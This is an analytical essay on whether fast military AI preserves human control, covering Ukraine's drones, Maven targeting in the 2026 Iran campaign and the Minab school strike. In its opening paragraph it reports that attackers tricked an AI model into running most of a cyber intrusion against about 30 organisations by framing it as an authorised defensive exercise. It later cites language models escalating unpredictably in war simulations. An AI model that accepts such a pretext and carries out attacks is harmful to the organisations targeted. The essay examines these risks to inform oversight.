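Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that fast machines open a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a machine exercises before anyone can step in. He gives three causes. A machine that acts by default may finish before a human reviews the action, which he calls an "authority vacuum". A series of steps that each look harmless may add up to serious harm. An enemy may also trick an AI system into treating a forbidden action as permitted, as happened in a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025. The attackers presented the operation to a capable AI model as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model carried out most of an intrusion against about 30 organisations, with humans taking part at only a handful of points.

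Oktenli goes too far in saying that anything a machine finishes before a human can intervene happened, in practice, without authority, because people can grant authority in advance. A sailor who switches the Phalanx gun to automatic has authorised it to fire at incoming missiles, even though she can't judge each shot. A commander likewise grants authority before the machine acts, whether under meaningful human command or an ordinary mission order. During the attack, the commander lacks control, in the sense of a way to correct it. "Control vacuum" would be a better name for this than "authority vacuum", which would fit the worse case in which a machine does something that nobody ever authorised.

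His remedies are more persuasive than the name. He wants a mechanism outside the AI system to control permission to act, so that an enemy who misleads the AI cannot also mislead the mechanism. He also wants the machine to pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if nobody authorises the action. Its freedom to act should depend on what the action would affect. For example, it might move or collect more sensor data by itself but need a person's approval to attack near protected civilian buildings.

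Aborting by default solves the timing problem for attacks that can wait. If the officer in the timing table is too slow, the drone doesn't dive. It works badly for a ship under missile attack, where doing nothing may kill the crew. It also gives the enemy a reason to jam the link, because blocking an approval stops the attack, a drawback the captain accepted near the hospital.

Oktenli's remedies do less to address harmless steps that add up to harm. The mechanism would check each action against the importance of its target, but as he explains, checking actions one at a time misses the pattern. Suppose a drone closes a road, another closes the next road, and a third closes the last way out of a town full of civilians. No single closure might count as high-stakes. Somebody would also have to limit the sequence, for example by requiring that one road always stay open, and that takes foresight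 that mission orders often lack.

He also says that the answer is not to slow machines down to human speed. Yet requiring a person's approval for the gravest attacks slows those attacks to human speed. This seems a sensible trade, but it means a commander can't have both full machine speed and a real veto over the same strike.

### The case that speed strengthens control

Supporters of faster decisions have an argument of their own:

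1. Routine work takes up much of a commander's attention, and software can do it.
2. She can spend the time she saves on the decisions that most need her.
3. She can also set limits for her machines in advance, when she is rested and has advice.
4. A commander who reacts too late has little control over events.
5. So faster machines can leave her with more control than slower ones.

The claim that people may react too late has the longest record of evidence. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) found that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with supervised autonomous modes, for attacks too fast for a person to answer. If a ship's crew insisted on approving every shot, they would fully control the gun but could not fire it in time to protect the ship. However, these weapons work in a fairly simple setting, against targets that are easy to tell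 apart from civilians, so their record provides little evidence about autonomous weapons on a city street.

The Cipher Brief makes a similar case about cyber defence. It cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. A defender who sends every repair to a person for review may lose the network while waiting. Speed probably strengthens control here because an engineer can usually undo a bad repair, but this reasoning does not apply to strikes, which are irreversible.

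Setting limits in advance also helps because people in combat are tired and frightened, and they often have to act on the first explanation that fits. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes how this led to friendly fire in Afghanistan in August 2009. He was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers on a climb from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire. The fire hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

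Ramos thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he does not want a machine to decide. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, but that close combat on the ground requires judgement. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier reads intent from the context, which Ramos thinks software cannot do because it only compares patterns. He does not expect more data and computing power to remove this limit.

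His story is better evidence for machine help than for human judgement, because the human judgement in it was wrong even though the soldiers around him were highly trained and agreed with one another. His claim about a permanent limit is a prediction about AI, and one incident can't settle it. His point about responsibility is stronger. He told his commander at once that the decision and the blame were his, which no machine could have done in the same sense. His experience also suggests a good use for speed, since a warning that arrives in two seconds gives a tired officer a reason to stop and ask again.

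People who write limits in calm conditions can still overlook something, as the captain overlooked the trucks with the floating bridge when writing the order. Setting limits beforehand makes up for only some of the decision time lost during the attack.

### Where the saved time goes

Software that handles routine work may leave people more time to deliberate, depending on how they use the time it saves. In another invented example, a team spends 12 minutes on each strike, nine collecting information and three deciding, until new software cuts the nine minutes to one.

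| What the team does | Strikes per hour | Time to decide on each |
|---|---|---|
| Works without the software | 5 | 3 min |
| Spends all the saving on deciding | 5 | 11 min |
| Decides as before and strikes more often | 15 | 3 min |
| Strikes as often as it can with a minute's thought | 30 | 1 min |

The software is the same in the last three rows. Supporters tend to have the second row in mind and critics the fourth, but the third is perhaps the most interesting because it looks harmless. The team gives each strike as much thought as before, but if one strike in 20 is still wrong, it now makes three mistakes every four hours instead of one. Someone who judges control strike by strike would miss that people living nearby now see three times as many wrong strikes.

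The experiments so far suggest that people use the time saved by faster decisions to produce more, not to deliberate longer. The captain who described the Air Force's MASH experiment measured its benefit by the number of taskings finished, and players in CSBA's mosaic wargames used their software to run more operations at once. Participants in neither experiment were asked to use the saved time for deliberation, so that result was unlikely to appear. But armies that measure success by the number of targets will probably produce more of them. The Senate committee that wants to write human judgement into law also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

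Striking more often is sometimes right. A brigade facing 50 tanks needs to hit many of them quickly, and spending 11 minutes on each could endanger its own soldiers. A commander could still decide beforehand how to divide the time saved between more strikes and longer review. She might let the team work at full speed against armoured vehicles in open country but limit the reviewers' workload near a town by capping the number of proposals each one handles.

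### Escalation between two fast systems

Two militaries can each keep their machines within their orders and still get into a fight that neither government wanted. Suppose a patrol drone drifts close to a foreign warship, and the ship's software jams it. The drone's owners have told their coastal battery to treat jamming as an attack, so the battery fires at the ship. The ship has orders to destroy any battery that fires on it, so it fires back. If each step takes 20 seconds, the exchange takes a minute, and a minister who needs 15 minutes for a briefing won't hear of it until the fighting has begun. Each rule probably looked defensive to the staff who wrote it, but neither staff could see the danger of the combination because neither had the other's orders.

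On May 6, 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. An automatic five-second pause on a futures exchange helped to stop the fall, and prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. Paul Scharre has used the episode to warn of a similar accident in warfare, a "flash war". An exchange can halt all its traders at once, but nobody has the power to pause both sides in a war. The two sides would have to agree on a pause beforehand and trust each other to build it into their systems.

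RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues (2020) reported that the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also switched their systems between levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This suggests a second risk, that a government might deliberately give up some control as a threat. One game with imagined technology is not enough to estimate how likely such escalation is.

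Later work has looked more at what AI systems would do than at how fast they would do it. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and the simulation was turn-based, so reacting first gave no advantage. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) does address speed, arguing that compressed timelines could accelerate a crisis and leave fewer chances to calm it. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it, and there is still little direct evidence for it.

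Speed might also help governments to hold back. If a ship can shoot down a missile automatically, its government has time to ask whether the launch was a mistake. Without that defence, leaders might feel that they had to strike first or retaliate before they knew what had happened. So it matters a great deal whether an army automates its defence or its retaliation, because automatic interception ends an exchange if it works, while automatic return fire extends it. At the extreme end of this range, the Senate draft prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

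The distinction between defence and attack can be hard to maintain in a conventional fight. In the example of the drone and the warship, the battery first fired in response to jamming, and its owners would have called that defence. The April revision of US targeting doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI but, as NDTV reported, does not provide them.

### One strike, a battle and a war

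People disagree about how speed affects human control partly because they mean control of different things. An officer can control a strike, a commander can control a battle, and a government can control a war. Faster machines may increase one kind of control while reducing another.

| | What control means | How speed can help | How speed can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strike | Somebody can stop or change this attack | Software warns of a hospital or friendly troops in time | The attack is over before anyone can judge it |
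| A battle | The commander can shift forces and priorities as things change | She learns of a change sooner and responds while it still matters | There are more actions than she can follow |
| A war | Political leaders can limit the fighting and end it | A working defence gives them time to talk | An exchange escalates before they hear of it |

When a ship's gun fires automatically, the crew gives up control of each shot, but the captain gains control of the battle because a ship that survives can still carry out the captain's plan. Most people accept that trade-off at sea. It is much harder to defend in a town, where a wrong shot is likely to kill a civilian rather than waste ammunition. An army could also control its strikes carefully and still lose control of the war. Even if its officers spent three minutes on every target, the enemy's government might conclude from the total number of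 strikes that it faced an invasion.

Lacey's case for taking humans out of the loop is mainly about battles. Even if his machines won them, they might win too quickly for their government to offer terms, or destroy the enemy headquarters that could have accepted those terms. Ramos writes mainly about the single strike. His advice to keep a person in every lethal decision on the ground could be right, but an army that followed it might still lose some battles.

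Control of a war includes being able to stop it, and machines that fight without a radio link make that harder, for reasons that have little to do with how fast they shoot. Suppose the governments in the river battle agree to a ceasefire at 7 pm. The captain's robots lost their link at 6, and her order lets them carry on until dark at 8.30. For an hour and a half they could attack a tank whose crew believed the war was over. A lieutenant at the bridge might hear the news from a runner, or wonder why the enemy had got out of their vehicles and lit cigarettes. The captain could have limited her robots to, say, 30 minutes of fighting without contact, but then the enemy could have opened the north bridge by jamming her radio for half an hour.

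## What recent wars show

Few machines in recent wars have had as much freedom as the captain's six robots, which could hunt tanks for hours without human contact. In Ukraine people still steer most drones by remote control, and in the American campaign against Iran in 2026, AI mainly helped staff officers choose targets for missiles and aircraft. Both wars therefore test only parts of the concept. Much of what the public knows about these wars comes from anonymous sources or from officials, soldiers and manufacturers, who have reasons to make the technology look good.

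### Two battles by remote control

In December 2024 the 13th brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with machines alone. Petraeus and Flanagan say it was reportedly the first offensive operation of its kind. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defences. Some drones provided surveillance while others dropped bombs or dived into their targets. The attack destroyed the Russian positions, and Ukrainian infantry then took ground that they still held in March 2026.

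People controlled the whole assault. The pilots sat in separate places, watched the same video feeds and timed their moves by hand, and the machines did not communicate with one another. Petraeus and Flanagan make this clear, but they also call the machines "autonomous" in passing. Such wording may be why people come to think of a remotely controlled attack as one carried out by robots.

The brigade's main gain was safety, since it exposed no soldier during the initial assault. It also lost no machine to jamming, which Petraeus and Flanagan attribute to careful planning and disciplined communications. It is unclear whether the assault was faster than an infantry attack on similar positions, because nobody seems to have compared the two. Coordinating that many machines by hand could easily have made it slower. The difficulty of the task is also hard to judge without knowing how many Russians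 were defending.

A year later, Ukrainian ground robots reportedly held frontline positions for 45 days straight. According to an opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, operators controlled the robots from safe locations and had to reload them every 48 hours. Ukrainian officials called it a first in modern warfare. A commander in the Third Army Corps remarked that "robots do not bleed", though the article does not attribute any of the figures to the corps.

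This claim rests on the officials' word, and the number of days means little unless we know how often the robots were attacked. Repelling an attack every morning would have been remarkable, but holding a quiet sector would mostly have shown that the robots' batteries and radios worked. In either case, their advantage was endurance rather than quick decisions, since remote operators can work in shifts.

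### Why Ukraine wants more autonomy

Ukraine has three strong reasons to want autonomous machines even if they decide no faster than people, and one is jamming. Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that the Russians will jam or spoof the control link within minutes. A drone that depends on the link is then useless. Both armies increasingly use machines that switch to onboard software when this happens and carry on until the link returns or the mission ends. Their success depends on how well the operators programmed them beforehand for whatever might happen while the link is down.

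Losses among operators are another reason. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, hunts the people who fly Ukraine's drones. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade said it had lost up to 70% of its operators in one week. Wounded soldiers now wait between one and three days for evacuation, so they may lose a limb to an injury that surgeons could once have treated easily. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to get drone operators off the battlefield. His first step is to let them fly from anywhere in the country, and his eventual aim is full autonomy. Flying remotely may well increase the need for autonomy, because an operator hundreds of kilometres away presumably depends on more relays, any of which can fail.

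Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Fedorov said on taking office that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that two million men of military age were evading mobilisation. Frontline units have 50 to 60% of the people they should have, and some have as few as 30%. It can take up to six people to carry out one strike with a small first-person-view drone. Software that let two people do the same job would help Ukraine even if each strike took as long as before.

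The United States has plenty of soldiers by comparison, but it too has reason to keep them out of the enemy's reach. After Iran shot down an American F-15E fighter in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS.

These pressures make autonomy attractive for reasons that have little to do with Boyd or decision cycles. They also make human review harder to preserve, because an army that automates for lack of people probably has few to spare for checking the machines.

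### How much of the drone war is autonomous

CSIS estimates that drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials credit them with more than 80% of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that Ukraine produced about 3.5 million drones in 2025 and could perhaps produce seven million in 2026. They also estimate that some 200,000 remotely controlled drones take off in Ukraine every month.

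None of these figures measures autonomy, though a reader could easily mistake the 80% figure for a measure of it. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that drones with AI-assisted targeting, which can find and strike a target without continuous human control, number "in the thousands among millions" of remotely controlled ones. That is less than 1% of the total. The AI-assisted drones' share of strikes could be higher, since units may save them for places with heavy jamming, but nobody appears to have published a count.

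The long-range drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities are another source of confusion. CSIS counted about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025 alone, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Many of these drones have no pilot, but they simply fly to coordinates that somebody entered before launch and do not select targets themselves.

Where Ukrainian drones have some autonomy, it usually covers only part of the flight. The Cipher Brief lists steering in the last moments of an attack, navigating through jamming and avoiding collisions, and contrasts these with choosing targets independently. Such a drone is semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms. It gives the unit that launches it more freedom, since the commander can still strike after losing the link, but nobody can then call the drone off.

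Automatic targeting systems still have trouble detecting camouflaged targets. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets. Manufacturers rarely play down their own technology, so his remark is more believable than most claims in this field. The figure may soon be outdated, however, because Ukraine updates its drone software about every two weeks.

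It is unclear whether anyone has gone further than this. CSIS says that not even Russia's V2U drone is completely autonomous, but later in the same paper it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Public knowledge of the V2U relies heavily on Ukrainian intelligence, which has good access to wreckage but also an interest in stressing the threat. Even an accurate description of what the drone can do would not show how often Russian crews let it choose a target.

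Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is meant to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The reasoning is the same as for the automatic guns on ships, since an object flying at a city at night is much less likely to be a civilian than a truck on a road. The Cipher Brief describes what the Octopus is designed to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of its hits and misses.

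### The software that ties it together

Ukraine's Delta system is the best evidence from either war that software can widen junior commanders' choices. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. It grew as units asked for more, and it now manages drone traffic, identifies friendly forces, provides live video with AI analysis and carries secure messages. It draws on drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots. CSIS stresses that Delta's makers built it for soldiers at the front, not to help a commander micromanage the whole force.

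Russia has taken a similar approach. It has in effect shelved a 20-year-old project to connect all its forces from the top down. Instead, it is building Svod, its counterpart to Delta, and its drone units use Glaz/Groza, a set of programs that civilians developed.

With a system like Delta, a company commander can see and act on information she once had to request from headquarters. But a brigade commander can watch live video too. Nobody has published a comparison of how much Ukrainian company commanders decided for themselves before and after Delta arrived.

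The system has also sped up strikes. The Cipher Brief reports that cheap drones and AI-driven identification have cut the time between finding and attacking a target from days to minutes. But the Russians have been making much the same change, so Ukraine may have gained little tempo from the extra speed.

In Ukraine, the main worry about human control is the number of targets people have to review. Avengers, an AI platform connected to Delta, can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in video from drones and cameras. It does not fire weapons. People confirm the targets and decide which are worth the ammunition. The Cipher Brief asks whether tired analysts will approve recommendations they cannot properly assess, and says this has already happened in Gaza.

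If a careful review took three minutes, 12,000 reviews would take 600 hours, a week's work for 15 people. Even an army as short of soldiers as Ukraine's could find 15 reviewers. The real load might be much heavier if most detections arrive during attacks, or if the reviewers are also flying drones. The volume alone therefore does not prove that human review in Ukraine is a fiction or that it works.

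### AI and the pace of the Iran campaign

The United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that the total had passed 5,500 by March 11. The day before, waves of strikes had hit Iran almost every hour, according to WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*. 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site summarising an article in The Atlantic, puts the Pentagon's figure for the first weeks at 13,000.

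Much of the planning ran through the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that merges more than 150 sources of data and helps staff move a target from first report to strike. Officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that work on target lists now took minutes, down from hours in earlier conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Cooper said in his video that AI could turn hours or even days of work into seconds. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (2026) cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

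Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. CSIS describes it as a tool for intelligence and targeting that was not built to plan missions or direct thousands of machines. Cooper said humans would always decide what to shoot and when, and later told reporters that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

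A named admiral and anonymous investigators, who otherwise have little reason to agree, both say that AI made targeting work much faster. Their agreement is the firmest evidence of higher tempo from any recent war. Planners also wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is close to what Boyd meant by getting inside an enemy's decision cycle. How much the software contributed to the result is unknown, and the pace also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in range.

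There is much less evidence about commanders' freedom. The officials said the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for settling on targets. They described a large headquarters carrying out instructions from above, but did not say whether any captain or squadron leader had more latitude than before.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg's investigation. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reported. Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. In May Cooper said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable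 intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, but the US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

The school quickly became an example of what AI does in war. Investigators have given reporters a more complicated account, involving the data, the people who should have checked it, and the software.

The outdated data is the best established of these. The building stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). But the analyst used a tool that was not connected to the official target database.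 Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, and nobody corrected the entry.

That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement is years late. The Washington Post (2026) also wrote in March that an intelligence error on the target list was probably to blame. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cited a person familiar with the preliminary findings, who said that Centcom had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Staff working from that database with paper maps would also have identified the site as a naval facility.

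Human review should have caught the mistake. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting who had called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that old imagery is common and that a targeter's first data are "just the start". He called the attack a failure of basic targeting standards. American doctrine includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Centcom used it for Minab. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

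There were also far fewer people to check targets. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's own team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had left them out of the planning. If comparing a target with recent satellite images takes ten minutes, one person would need about four working weeks to check 1,000 targets, while ten people would need a little over two working days. The officials did not know whether such a review would have saved the school, but the football pitch suggests it had a fair chance.

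The software's role is the most disputed. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old label, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. No one has reported that a program mistook an image of the school for a naval base. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are alarming but seem to have little to do with Minab, because the wrong label was already in the records.

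Maven may also have failed by giving no warning. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Centcom staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a different account from three of CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and the people who trusted Maven were using another. The difference matters for the argument about control. If there were no warnings,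 the staff relied on a check that did not exist, which is a kind of automation bias, whereas if there were, the software worked and people in a hurry overrode it.

Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already found some. If so, a fast automated check could have made the strike on the school less likely, and Maven lacked one in February because of a choice to build other features first.

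On the evidence so far, software probably did not create the error at Minab, but it helped a headquarters turn an unreliable database into a list of strikes very quickly, at a time when the Pentagon had cut most of the staff whose job was to consider harm to civilians. That bears out the fear that armies will not restore lost review time, although the staff here had days, rather than seconds, to remove the school from the list. Its label gave them no reason to check it. A human approved the strike, but that did not protect the children.

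### What the inquiries have established

Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to investigate the strike, and Centcom received the findings in April. An official quoted by KEYT said the later delay was due to the need to investigate further, because the failures went back years and involved many people. But a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the site of the school.

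By September, Bloomberg's sources said the report on the Iran school strike was nearly complete. In October, people familiar with the matter said Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would never begin if the investigation never officially ended. As of November 22, the Pentagon had not publicly explained the strike.

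On September 17, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, because it attacked while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The White House dismissed the findings. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said that American forces had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not verify it properly. This reason for the strike does not appear in the accounts of the database. Perhaps old and new intelligence both led American forces to target the school, but only the Pentagon's report could settle that.

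The day before, on September 16, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington on military AI and human rights. The commission is a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives and is not one of the committees that oversee the Pentagon. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions that AI supports. Minab fits that warning, but the hearing added no facts about it. The witness list included nobody from Centcom or Palantir, who could say what appeared on the screens in February.

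### The cases against the three claims

Most of the published evidence concerns remote control or decision support, so many of the entries below are marked "untested". An entry counts as support only if it bears on what the concept promises. The robots used near Kharkiv, for example, don't count because people controlled them and delegated nothing to them.

| Case | The machines' part | Wider autonomy for commanders | Higher tempo | Preserved control |
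|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault near Kharkiv, December 2024 | Remotely controlled throughout | Untested | Untested; no comparison with an infantry attack | Untested; people steered everything |
| 45-day robot defence, late 2025 | Remotely controlled, on officials' word | Untested | Untested; the gain was endurance | Untested; people steered everything |
| Drones that continue when jammed | Navigate or finish an attack by themselves | Supported; a unit can strike after losing its link | Untested | Untested; no public record of wrong hits |
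| V2U and Octopus | May choose targets without approval | Untested | Untested | Untested; accounts cover abilities, not results |
| Delta and Avengers | Share information and detect targets | Supported, though superiors can watch too | Untested; strikes are faster on both sides | Untested; people confirm targets, but how carefully is unknown |
| Targeting in Iran, 2026 | Helped staff to list and rank targets | Untested | Supported, though the software's share is unknown | Contradicted at Minab, where approval did not catch outdated data |
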